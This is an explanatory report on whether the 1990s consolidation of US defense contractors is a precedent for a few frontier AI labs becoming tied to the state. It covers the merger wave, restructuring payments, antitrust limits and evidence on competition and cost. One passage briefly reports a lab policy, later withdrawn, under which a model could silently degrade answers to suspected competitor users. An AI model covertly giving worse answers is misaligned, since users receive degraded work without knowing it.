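# Post–Cold War defense contractor consolidation as a precedent for an AI oligopoly aligned with the state

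## What is being compared, and why?

In the 1990s the number of large US defense contractors fell from dozens to a handful, and the armed forces and those few firms have depended heavily on each other since. Some writers think the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are also becoming a small group of private firms so closely tied to the government that neither side can easily do without the other. How well the precedent fits determines whether thirty years of defense records on prices, delays and political influence are a rough guide to what to expect from AI or a misleading one.

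When the Cold War ended, the government cut its defense budget. Officials of the Department of Defense (DoD, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) told the industry that there would not be enough work for everyone, most famously at a 1993 dinner that one guest nicknamed the Last Supper. *The Pentagon Spent Decades Consolidating the Defense Industry*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, gives the standard count of 51 prime contractors at the start and five dominant ones by the early 2000s, with thousands of suppliers gone. The five are Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon Technologies), Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. In fiscal year 2025, Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion from defense contracts and RTX took in $35 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub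 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University. Palantir, which sells data software, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance systems, each took in about $0.9 billion, though they have grown faster than almost any other contractor.

A frontier AI lab develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026 the US government deals mainly with four: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The DoD commissioned prototypes from all four in July 2025. Meta, which also has a large AI lab, is a plausible fifth. Chinese developers fall outside the comparison because the DoD does not buy from them. Anthropic has a worse standing with the government than the other three because in February 2026 it was declared a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security. Military use of commercial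 AI is already broad. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) published a count of 1.7 million active users on GenAI.mil, the DoD's platform for commercial AI models, or more than 42 percent of the defense workforce. The writer had directed defense strategy at Google's public-sector arm, which helped build the platform, so some of the piece's enthusiasm reflects a supplier's view.

### Four terms

A *prime contractor* (or prime) contracts directly with the government for a whole system and manages the subcontractors. For example, Lockheed Martin is the prime for the F-35 fighter. The government pays Lockheed Martin, which finds and supervises the firms that make many of the parts.

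An *oligopoly* is a market with a few sellers, each large enough to affect the others. Three airlines on one route form an oligopoly, since a fare cut by one forces the other two to respond. A *monopsony* is a market with one buyer, or one dominant buyer. The US Navy is practically the only customer for an American shipyard that builds nuclear-powered submarines. Defense combines the two, so a seller that loses a contract may have no other customer, and the buyer may be unable to replace a seller it loses.

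A *state-aligned oligopoly* is a few legally separate firms whose interests, staff and decisions are closely tied to the government's. For example, a country might have three telephone companies that are not state-owned and compete for subscribers. But retired officials sit on their boards, the interior ministry is their best customer, and they cut off lines when it asks. The term doesn't specify whether the government steers the companies or the reverse, which can be hard to tell from outside.

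AI Now Institute's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* claims that American AI is already in roughly this condition, with exclusive procurement and land deals that keep power among a few firms. The piece, a short introduction to an interview, does not document the claim. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes close relations between the military and all four labs. Alignment in this sense requires close relations, but a customer and a supplier can have them and still pursue different ends.

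### How firms concentrate power without merging

The defense firms consolidated by buying each other, but the leading AI labs have stayed separate, so the comparison works only if a few companies can come to dominate a market in another way.

One route to concentration is dependence on a shared supplier. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and few companies own enough of it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how this need led OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing from their data centers and profit from rising demand whichever lab is ahead. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), doesn't capture this dependence. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers, so five firms with a fifth of the market each score 5 × 0.2² = 0.2,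 and a monopoly scores 1. If all five rent their computers from one company, the score is still 0.2, even though that company can disadvantage or favor any of them.

A company can also own the platform through which other companies reach the customer. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations, although taxpayers paid for its development (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others work inside it as tools. Toh and Ayoub add that Saildrone and Shield AI, two start-ups that make unmanned vehicles, rely on Palantir for key components, so Palantir gains even when its competitors win contracts.

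Partial purchases make it even harder to tell merged companies from separate ones. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for the Army, and hired its chief executive to run Meta's AI lab. A dominant buyer can also make separate sellers behave alike. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that one official saw the dispute with Anthropic as a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs.

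None of these ties shows that the labs coordinate. Toh and Ayoub raise only the concern that military AI "may end up replacing one form of market concentration with another."

### The analogy at its strongest

*When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026) makes the comparison most directly. Dubach published the essay on his own website on March 1. Two days earlier, the government had broken with Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on a classified military network. Dubach thought the economics of the episode would matter more in the end than the ethical dispute most commentators saw in it.

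His model is Lockheed, which started out building civilian aircraft, needed a government loan guarantee in 1971, and now earns 92.5 percent of its revenue from government contracts. The shift took about fifty years. He expects AI labs to become defense contractors faster, through access to classified networks and government-funded computing instead of mergers.

The argument begins with AI companies' need for steady income. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were spending billions of dollars a year more than they earned, and government contracts offered income that lasts for years and does not disappear when a rival releases a better model. About 56 percent of DoD contract dollars go through agreements that leave the quantity open, run for five years and can be extended. Contracts can also grow, as Palantir's for the Maven Smart System did, from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

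Secrecy can also create *lock-in*, a buyer's inability to change supplier without large cost or delay. Dubach argues that once a supplier's product is embedded in a classified system, switching becomes almost prohibitively expensive. A senior official made the same point about Claude, conceding to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

Classified work also requires staff with security clearances. A clearance takes 243 days on average, and employers cannot fill an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 cleared positions. A lab that wants this work must therefore build a second organization with its own hiring, buildings and security rules, and the first lab to do so gains a lead that rivals cannot close quickly. That lab arguably then has a strong reason to keep winning the contracts that pay for the organization. It can become a defense contractor without anyone there deciding that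 it should, as long as each step looks sensible after the previous one.

Some of Dubach's figures are weaker than his reasoning. Dubach reads the DoD's request of $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026 as a sevenfold rise in the AI budget. Toh and Ayoub say the money is for "autonomy and autonomous systems," a category that includes drones and remotely operated weapons, so much of it would never go to companies that make language models. The category also leaves out other military spending on AI. Dubach calls the growth of government revenue a one-way ratchet, but at Palantir, his blueprint for the labs, the government's share of revenue fell from 58.2 percent in 2021 to 53.7 percent in fiscal year 2025 as commercial sales grew. His chart of government revenue shares also lists 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic, without a source.

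Dubach raises one objection himself. He cites the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, who found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded defense research brings a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry. On that evidence, military money adds to civilian research rather than crowding it out. Dubach answers that the volume of research can grow while its subjects narrow to what the military wants. He also says he is more confident of the direction than of the timing.

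### Who else makes the comparison, and who prefers another

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Alex Pascal, who spent seven years at the White House, make a related argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), which uses traditional defense contracting "as an analogy." They complain that the DoD keeps returning to the same firms after overruns, delays and failures because it has few alternatives and has already spent so much on the work. They expect AI contracting to repeat the pattern. They also warned, seventeen months before the break with Anthropic, that a contractor's leaders might withhold a critical product over a political disagreement with the government.

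Amos Toh, a co-author of the Brennan Center report, and Margaret Mullins, a former adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, published their version of the comparison in October 2026. They regard AI as the latest stage of a policy that began by the end of the 1970s, under which the government outsourced technology development and gave up its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. In their account, the mergers of the 1990s are one episode in the history of that policy.

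Dubach expects the labs to depend on the government, while these writers fear that the government will depend on the labs. Both can happen at once, and Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, an article in a German economics magazine, argues that mutual dependence shifts power from the state to a handful of companies. A long classified contract is therefore evidence of the state's hold over a lab on Dubach's account, but of the lab's hold over the state on the other.

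Mullins (2025) also disputes the history behind the popular analogy. In *The Myths of the Last Supper*, she dates concentration, dependence and the industry's political power to the 1950s, when permanent military spending, very complex weapons and a single buyer came together. In her account, the dinner may have sped up a consolidation already under way. If she is right, anyone looking for the same pattern in AI should watch for those three conditions, and the absence of a merger wave would be weak evidence against it.

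Some researchers already count the labs as part of the defense industry, not as a separate industry that resembles it. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* describes technology giants and arms producers as two sectors that are fusing. According to Valori's *IA militare e lobbying*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sorts the military AI industry into four groups: long-established contractors, newer defense firms and start-ups, technology giants, and suppliers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that the labs make.

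Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the worry about a handful of labs but compares AI to railroads, telecommunications, oil and electricity. In this comparison, the people at risk are the researchers and businesses shut out of an essential resource, and the remedy is wider access, which Konwinski would provide through a well-funded research commons. This comparison is compatible with the one to defense contractors. Sitaraman and Pascal write about defense contracting but also borrow a remedy from railroad regulation. US law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, and Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers.

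*Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes an ordinary procurement process in which the DoD has unusual requirements, companies decide whether to meet them and at what price, and the DoD picks a supplier. In this account, the dispute with Anthropic was part of that process until the government threatened the company with more than the loss of its contracts.

### Five features to test

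The comparison could hold on some features and fail on others, so it is better to take them separately.

The *number of sellers* is similar, with five primes and four labs, but the primes specialize, and the DoD may find only one or two bidders for a particular ship or aircraft, whereas the labs sell rival versions of roughly the same thing. It is more useful to count the suppliers that could take over a given job. Eight months after the break, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the DoD had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, could raise the number of possible replacements, an option that doesn't exist for fighter jets. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives preliminary reasons to think that a diverse supply of open models might benefit the DoD.

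*Dependence on one buyer* is partly a matter of revenue, and the primes differ widely in how much of theirs comes from the state. By Dubach's figures, Lockheed Martin gets 92.5 percent of its revenue from government and RTX gets 55 percent, while Boeing gets 35.8 percent from defense. An AI lab could therefore resemble one prime and not another. Showing that the DoD depends on a particular lab requires separate evidence.

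*Movement of staff and joint lobbying* could make separate firms act as a bloc. In what is called the revolving door, people move between government posts and the firms that government buys from or regulates. For example, Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board, and Michael Obadal left Anduril and became undersecretary of the Army. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that companies invited to advise on military AI rules may gain undue influence over them. Rivals could use that influence for a common purpose or against each other.

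Defense contractors and AI companies differ in their *control over how the product is used*. A company that sells a bomber does not choose its targets. With AI, the military mostly rents access, which according to Toh and Mullins limits its ability to control and oversee the models. The seller can also change the product after the sale. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted, and then withdrew, a policy that could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. But the military has bargaining power as a buyer. Axios reported that by February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the DoD's unclassified systems.

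The last feature is *what power the product gives its holder*. A missile maker cannot lawfully fire its missiles and gains nothing by keeping them. A lab can use its best model for its own research and business, sell it to millions of customers besides the government, and decide who gets access. If AI becomes the general productive resource that Konwinski expects, much of a lab's power will come from outside its government contracts, and a comparison based only on those contracts will leave that power out.

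## What caused the merger wave of the 1990s?

Four of the five largest prime defense contractors took roughly their present shape between 1994 and 1997. The usual explanation is that they merged because Pentagon officials told them to, which would mean the government created its own oligopoly. But if the firms would have merged anyway, a similar group of dominant firms could form in AI without any official wanting it.

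### From falling budgets to the Last Supper

Many contractors entered the 1990s more dependent on the military than they had been for years. Under President Reagan, defense spending rose while commercial orders dried up. Mullins cites government figures showing that the military's share of aircraft output grew from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, by which time 93 percent of shipyard work was for the military. Martin Marietta and Lockheed had also taken on debt to fight off takeovers.

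Defense spending peaked in 1985 and then fell for a decade. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, Hensel (2007) calculated that total defense spending fell 34.8 percent after inflation between fiscal years 1985 and 1996, and that procurement, the part that buys equipment, fell 67.2 percent. Politicians put off canceling programs. The Reagan administration stretched them out over more years instead, Congress stopped Defense Secretary Cheney from canceling several under the first President Bush, and the Clinton administration went back to stretching them out.

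In 1992 Donald Yockey, the DoD's head of acquisition, told a group of defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not "dictate who will survive and who will not." Some firms had already begun to consolidate. Hughes Aircraft bought General Dynamics' missile business that year, and Martin Marietta agreed in November to buy General Electric's aerospace division.

The dinner took place in 1993. Hensel dates it to July, but Norman Augustine, who then ran Martin Marietta and gave the dinner its nickname, remembers the fall. In WBUR's 2023 radio program *The last supper*, Augustine said that Defense Secretary Les Aspin, who sat beside him, told him he would soon learn why he was there and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed 20 to 25 chief executives a chart of how many firms the DoD could afford in each of 16 classes of equipment.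 Augustine recalls that the number was two in six of the classes and only one in another seven.

Perry's chart fits what the DoD had concluded internally that year. *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) reports that a study had found the country needed two fighter makers instead of five, and one bomber maker instead of three. Like Yockey, Perry declined to choose which firms would survive. "We will stand by and watch it happen," he later said of the firms that would close.

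The DoD supported the mergers by agreeing to pay some of their costs and by taking the merging firms' side with the government's antitrust lawyers. Augustine says that when those lawyers made the General Electric deal difficult, he told the Pentagon that if it wanted the industry to consolidate, it should get the rest of the government to cooperate.

The main deals then came quickly.

| Year | Buyer | What it bought |
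|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Hughes Aircraft | General Dynamics' missile business |
| 1993 | Martin Marietta | General Electric's aerospace division |
| 1994 | Northrop | Grumman |
| 1995 | Lockheed | Martin Marietta (a merger that formed Lockheed Martin) |
| 1996 | Northrop Grumman | Westinghouse's electronic systems business |
| 1996 | Lockheed Martin | Most of Loral, an electronics firm |
| 1996 | Boeing | Rockwell's aerospace and defense units |
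| 1997 | Boeing | McDonnell Douglas |
| 1997 | Raytheon | The defense businesses of Texas Instruments and Hughes |
| 1998 | Lockheed Martin | Northrop Grumman (abandoned) |

Four mergers did most to create today's prime contractors: Northrop–Grumman, Lockheed–Martin Marietta, Boeing–McDonnell Douglas and Raytheon–Hughes. General Dynamics, the fifth prime contractor, spent the early part of the decade selling businesses, including its space systems division, which Martin Marietta bought. Firms also competed for the same targets. Northrop acquired Grumman by outbidding Martin Marietta, according to Brookings' *Merger Mania*.

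### How "payoffs for layoffs" worked

The payments were for restructuring costs, which are the costs of closing plants, laying off workers, and moving people and machines. The DoD had always paid its share of these when a contractor reorganized on its own. But it refused to pay them on contracts that passed to a new owner in a merger if the final price depended on the contractor's costs, as in a *cost-plus contract*, which repays the firm's allowed costs and adds a fee. The DoD saw no reason to pay more for the same work just because the contractor had a new owner.

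On July 21, 1993, the Defense Department dropped its refusal to reimburse restructuring costs on contracts acquired in a merger, on condition that the expected savings exceeded the costs. For example, a firm that bought a rival, took over its cost-plus radar contract and closed its radar plant could now charge that contract its share of the closure costs, usually spread over five years. The firm still had to pay its own merger lawyers and consultants.

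Only a small part of the policy fit the critics' name for it, "payoffs for layoffs." In *Defense Industry Restructuring*, Cooper (1997) told the Senate that the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had found that five merged firms had spent about $849 million on restructuring. More than half went to moving or disposing of buildings and equipment, and about a tenth went to benefits and services for laid-off workers.

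Congress was still uneasy, so in 1994 it required a senior official to certify, using audited figures, that savings would exceed costs. For mergers after September 1996, savings generally had to be at least double the costs.

On paper, the government saved much more than it paid. By September 1996 the DoD had paid $179.2 million and estimated its savings at $346.7 million, or $1.93 for every dollar paid. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), the auditors' last report in the series, covered seven mergers and put the totals at $314.7 million paid and $2,462.2 million saved. The Lockheed–Martin Marietta merger alone supposedly saved the DoD $1,406.6 million for a payment of $49.7 million. Without it, the return falls from nearly eight dollars per dollar paid to about four.

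There are good reasons to distrust the claimed savings. GAO's follow-up report, *Defense Industry Restructuring* (June 1997), explained that the costs were in the firms' accounts, but the savings were mostly future expenses that the firms expected to avoid. Early promises were much too optimistic. When FMC and Harsco combined their armored-vehicle businesses, the DoD eventually certified less than 15 percent of the savings the two companies had first told it to expect.

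Some of the savings would have come without a merger. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with cutting 1,153 support jobs in 1995 at its missiles and space business, where Lockheed had already planned to cut 849 that year. GAO thought this might have inflated the savings by $170 million. The auditors also couldn't determine whether the savings lowered prices. The Navy paid about 2 percent less per unit for a batch of test equipment after Martin Marietta absorbed the General Electric division, but the workers had also become more practiced at making it, and nobody could separate the two effects.

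The payments are a weak explanation for the mergers, because firms would have received most of the money under the old rule. Cooper reported that only $18 million of the first $179.2 million, about a tenth, resulted from the July 1993 change. He warned that the proportion might differ for later deals. If it stayed the same, the change would account for about $86 million of the $856 million that the DoD expected to pay for all seven mergers. That is little money for companies of this size, although firms could tell from the offer that the DoD would welcome a merger.

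### Did 51 contractors become five?

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of "aerospace and defense prime contractors" fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. This is the best-known statistic about the merger wave, and it comes from the 2002 report of a commission on the aerospace industry. It correctly traces which companies were absorbed into the five, but it is misleading as a count of competitors.

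An earlier version of the count, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in July 1998, traced five companies back to the 51 separate firms they had been 14 years before. The count therefore starts in about 1984, in the middle of the Reagan build-up. The 51 included major subcontractors as well as prime contractors. The five were the leading aerospace and electronics suppliers, and included Litton instead of General Dynamics, which is on the DoD's list.

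Greenfield and Brady (2008), in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions*, report seeing a diagram of this family tree at nearly every defense conference. They object that it leaves out new entrants and the growing share of the budget spent on services. Such a diagram can only show the number of firms shrinking, because it starts with today's survivors and traces their predecessors.

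It is more informative to count suppliers of one type of weapon at a time. The DoD's 2022 report does this for three dates.

| Weapon class | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
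| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

(Hensel gives four makers of tactical missiles in 1998, relying on a GAO report of that year.)

The number of suppliers of missiles, aircraft and launch vehicles did collapse, but four of the ten classes had only three or four suppliers before the wave began. A market with three equal suppliers has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.33, and the antitrust guidelines of the 1990s classified any market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. The DoD never had 51 firms to choose from when buying a tank during the decade. The number of firms building surface ships fell by three before 1998 and by three more afterward, so the mergers of the 1990s explain at most half of that decline.

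Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, found that the five largest contractors' share of defense contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. More than two-thirds of the money in 2000 still went to other firms, many of them selling things like fuel, food or construction.

In Greenfield and Brady's longer series, the top four firms' share averaged 17.7 percent from the 1960s through the 1980s, was 18.5 percent in 1990 and reached 28.1 percent in 1999. The previous record was 23.2 percent, in 1958, which gives some support to Mullins's view that concentration is as old as the permanent defense industry. The market became more dispersed below the top four, and the combined share of the top hundred fell for much of the 1990s.

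### Would the firms have merged anyway?

Augustine attributes the mergers to the Pentagon's message and the shrinking budget behind it. In his telling, the executives left the dinner knowing that the Pentagon could not support them all and that combining was the only way to avoid a set of weak companies with half-empty factories. He defends Perry's choice. Augustine was at the dinner, but he also assembled Lockheed Martin out of about 17 organizations and has an interest in describing the mergers as necessary.

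The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation well. Two sizable deals came before the dinner. Mullins also cites an estimate that the number of firms supplying the DoD in key sectors fell by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1987, mostly while the budget was growing. Greenfield and Brady point out that earlier cuts in defense spending had not set off mergers on this scale. Something else had to be different in the 1990s, and the obvious candidate is the merger wave across the whole American economy. Industry spokesmen cited both that wave and the loss of defense work as reasons for merging, according to Brookings.

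Hensel compared the two explanations by computing correlations in yearly data for 1992 to 2004. A correlation runs from –1 (two series always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they always move together). The number of defense mergers had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of mergers in the rest of the economy, and the dollar value of defense mergers had a correlation of 0.94 with the value of other mergers. The number of defense mergers had almost no correlation (–0.03) with total defense spending in the same year. Hensel concluded that the end of the Cold War mattered less than economic growth, the stock market and firms' fear of staying small while their rivals merged.

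That conclusion is stronger than her numbers support. Mergers take time to arrange and contractors depend on procurement, so the previous year's procurement spending is a better test. Its correlation with the number of defense mergers is –0.61, nearly as strong as the 0.65 for the wider economy. The large gap appears only in dollar values (0.94 against –0.39), and those data are poor. Greenfield and Brady, who used the same commercial database, noted that just over half of its aerospace and defense deals had no price. Thirteen yearly observations are also too few to settle much.

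Evidence also supports the budget explanation. The DoD's 2022 report cites a Boston Consulting Group study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year during spending downturns and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 2001.

Greenfield and Brady tried to separate three causes statistically. They explained the top four firms' share of contracts in each year from 1962 to 2006 with an equation of this form:

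share = a + b₁ (last year's share) + b₂ (last year's defense budget) + b₃ (Pentagon policy) + b₄ (mergers in the whole economy) + b₅ (time trend)

The policy term equals 1 from 1993 through 1997, when the DoD was promoting mergers, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient was not statistically significant. In their preferred version, which drops the policy term, the budget and economy-wide mergers both had modest effects in the expected direction. A $100 billion budget cut is associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the top four's share the next year, and a thousand extra mergers across the economy with a rise of about a quarter of a point. They concluded that budgets may have mattered more than "proclamations."

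The result on policy is inconclusive. The estimated effect was 0.8 percentage points a year, which is not small, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When policy is included in the equation, the budget also loses its statistical significance, probably because the Pentagon was encouraging mergers in the same few years that its budget was low. The method can't separate the effects of two causes that occurred at the same time.

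Brady and Greenfield looked at timing instead in a later paper, *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (2010). They searched for structural breaks, which are dates when a data series starts to behave differently, such as when a flat market share begins to climb. If Pentagon policy had driven the mergers, we would expect breaks in the defense data soon after 1993 without matching breaks in other data. They found breaks in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly in step with changes in the wider economy, and judged that economy-wide forces were the better explanation.

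Mullins relies on both sets of results and adds the history of foreign competition and debt. She did no new statistical work, so her account isn't another independent test.

The studies make a decent case that contractors would have wanted to merge whatever Perry said. But mergers also need government permission, and none of the studies tests what would have happened without it. Antitrust officials normally object when two of a market's three or four sellers combine, but in these years they mostly didn't. Joel Klein, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the Senate in 1998 that a number of defense mergers had gone unchallenged over the previous five years. Mullins concedes that the DoD's support may have shielded some deals from warranted challenges.

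Most likely, falling orders and a booming corporate takeover market gave the firms their motive to merge, and the Pentagon mainly helped by getting the deals approved. For AI, how the government responds to cloud partnerships and partial acquisitions of rivals is therefore more important to watch than any speech in favor of consolidation.

### Why the government said no in 1998

On July 2, 1997, Klein said that his division would do what it took to preserve effective competition in defense. The next day Lockheed Martin announced that it would buy Northrop Grumman. Augustine's explanation is that Washington had just backed Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas against European objections, and nobody had told the industry of a new policy. The Justice Department sued to block the $11.6 billion deal, the largest it had ever challenged, and the DoD supported the suit. The companies abandoned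 the deal in July 1998, two months before the scheduled trial.

The objection was partly to concentration. The combined company would have received 28 percent of the Pentagon's procurement and research budget and come close to a monopoly in some areas of electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving enemy sensors).

The other part concerned *vertical integration*, in which one firm makes both a finished product and its components. Lockheed Martin built fighters, and Northrop Grumman made radars and other electronics that could go into any company's aircraft. The merged firm could choose its own electronics without holding a competition and withhold them from Boeing. The problem had already come up in 1996, when McDonnell Douglas announced that it would stop buying parts from Loral once Lockheed Martin owned Loral. The Pentagon's acquisition chief wrote to urge McDonnell Douglas to keep buying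 the best product. The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, but the company refused.

Sources disagree about whether this was a new policy. Jacques Gansler, who headed acquisition at the time, said it was not. He argued that the DoD had always wanted efficiency with some competition left, and that mergers obviously had to stop before two firms became one. Greenfield and Brady tend to agree that circumstances had changed more than the policy had. That view is hard to reconcile with Perry's chart, if Augustine remembers it correctly, because officials in 1993 were willing to accept a single supplier in seven of their 16 classes.

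The DoD also changed how it bought weapons. In spring 1998, the Navy delayed bidding for a new destroyer, the DD-21, so that officials could press shipbuilders and electronics firms to form two competing teams, according to Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998). Reimbursement of restructuring costs also ended that year. Officials acted largely because they expected harm, since GAO's *Defense Industry* (April 1998) described the industry as more concentrated than at any time in 50 years but found little evidence yet of damage to military programs.

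The DoD still cannot block a merger itself. It studies each deal and advises the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can go to court or demand that the companies sell parts of their business. The DoD's advice carries unusual weight because it is often the only customer, but it doesn't always prevail or pursue its objections. In 2015, as Lockheed Martin was buying the helicopter maker Sikorsky, Frank Kendall, then the acquisition chief, spoke against a new round of mergers among the largest contractors, as The National Interest's *If You Want to Fix Defense Contracting, Mergers Aren't the Problem* recounts. The Sikorsky deal went through. The number of helicopter makers stayed at three, which may be why antitrust law offered little to stop it.

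By 2022 the DoD was asking for tougher review of further mergers and promising to support the antitrust agencies when a deal threatened its interests. It drew attention to vertical mergers, which had become more common. In January of that year the FTC sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, the last large independent American maker of missile engines, because Lockheed Martin could have used its control of the engines against rival missile makers. Lockheed Martin dropped the purchase in February. L3Harris, a defense electronics firm, bought Aerojet the following year, and the FTC did not sue.

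## What did fewer suppliers do to competition, cost and innovation?

The mergers of the 1990s made defense purchasing less competitive and shifted more of the risk of cost overruns to the government. The most careful study of costs did not find the increase that these changes should have caused. The large contractors have also become less inventive compared with other American companies, but it is much harder to tell whether the mergers caused this.

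In economic theory, a merger can either raise or lower costs. It removes a bidder, so the remaining firms can demand higher prices. But one large firm may also build a missile more cheaply than two smaller ones, since it needs only one factory and one design team. The DoD expected such savings when it backed the mergers.

### Isolating the effect of a merger

Carril and Duggan, two economists at Stanford, studied the effects of consolidation using 4.3 million DoD contract records from fiscal years 1985 to 2001. Each record covers one step that created or changed a contract, so a contract can have many records. The records list which firm won the contract, what the DoD was buying, whether it held a competition, how many firms bid and how it agreed to pay. The data exclude contracts below $25,000, and Carril and Duggan dropped classified contracts, which made up about 1.4 percent of spending.

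They sorted the actions into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, fuel and medical services, and followed each market for 17 years. Then they calculated the HHI of every market in every year and estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = market effect + year effect + β × HHI + error

The outcome might be the share of dollars that the DoD awarded without competition. The market effect accounts for lasting differences between markets, such as warships attracting fewer bidders than office supplies. The year effect accounts for changes that affect all markets at once, such as a new procurement law. After accounting for both effects, β is the change in the outcome that goes with a change in concentration.

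A plain estimate of β would be misleading because concentration and uncompetitive buying can rise together without a merger causing either. Suppose one firm finds a much better way to make radars. It wins more orders, which raises the HHI, and the DoD may stop holding competitions because everyone knows who will win. The bias can also go the other way, because contracts awarded without bidding may attract new firms to the market, which lowers the HHI.

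Carril and Duggan therefore used only the part of the change in HHI that a merger would cause mechanically. Two firms with market shares a and b contribute a² + b² to the index before they merge and (a + b)² afterward, an increase of 2ab. The economists calculated this increase from the firms' average shares in the three years before each merger, so nothing that happened after the merger could affect it.

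The increase depended on how much the two merging firms overlapped, which varied widely from market to market, as in the 1995 merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta.

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Mechanical rise in HHI | Actual rise the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons other than missiles | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
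| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The 1995 merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta removed a real competitor in missiles and research, but not in weapons, where Martin Marietta was a big seller and Lockheed sold almost nothing. If mergers weaken competition, bidding should have deteriorated after 1995 in missiles and research and stayed about the same in weapons. Carril and Duggan made this comparison across all 97 markets for the four largest approved mergers.

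They also checked whether new competitors offset the mergers. If other firms had replaced the one that disappeared, the actual HHI would have risen by less than the mechanical amount. On average it rose by slightly more, although the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Fewer bids and more cost-plus work

If two firms that each hold 10 percent of a market merge, the HHI rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. The preferred estimate of β for uncompetitive buying is 3.41, so the share of dollars that the DoD awards without competition or on a single bid would rise by 0.02 × 3.41, or about 7 percentage points, from the average of 42 percent to about 49 percent.

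The same merger also changes how the DoD pays. Under a *fixed-price contract*, the government pays an agreed price whatever the work costs the firm, so the firm loses money if it underestimates the cost. Carril and Duggan found that the fixed-price share of dollars falls by about 5 percentage points and the cost-plus share rises by the same amount. The cost-plus share was 15 percent in the average market, so this is an increase of about a third.

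These central estimates have wide margins. Their standard errors imply that the 7 points could plausibly be anything from 2 to 12, and the 5 points anything from about 1 to 10. The plain estimate, which does not use the mechanical HHI, is an increase in uncompetitive buying of less than 1 point. The economists attribute the gap to errors in measuring concentration and to new firms entering markets where the DoD had stopped asking for bids. Both explanations are reasonable, but an eightfold gap is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the increase.

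The formula also works only for modest changes in fairly open markets. The average HHI in the study was 0.065, well below the level that antitrust officials of the time considered concentrated. If two of three equal firms merged, the HHI would rise by 0.22 and the formula would predict a rise of 76 percentage points in uncompetitive buying, which is impossible from a starting point of 42 percent. The formula therefore can't reliably predict what would happen in a market of four AI labs.

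In Carril and Duggan's data, the share of defense contract actions that came from competitions rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000, so their result does not mean that defense buying as a whole became less competitive. The study compares markets and finds that competition did worse where merging firms had overlapped than where they had not.

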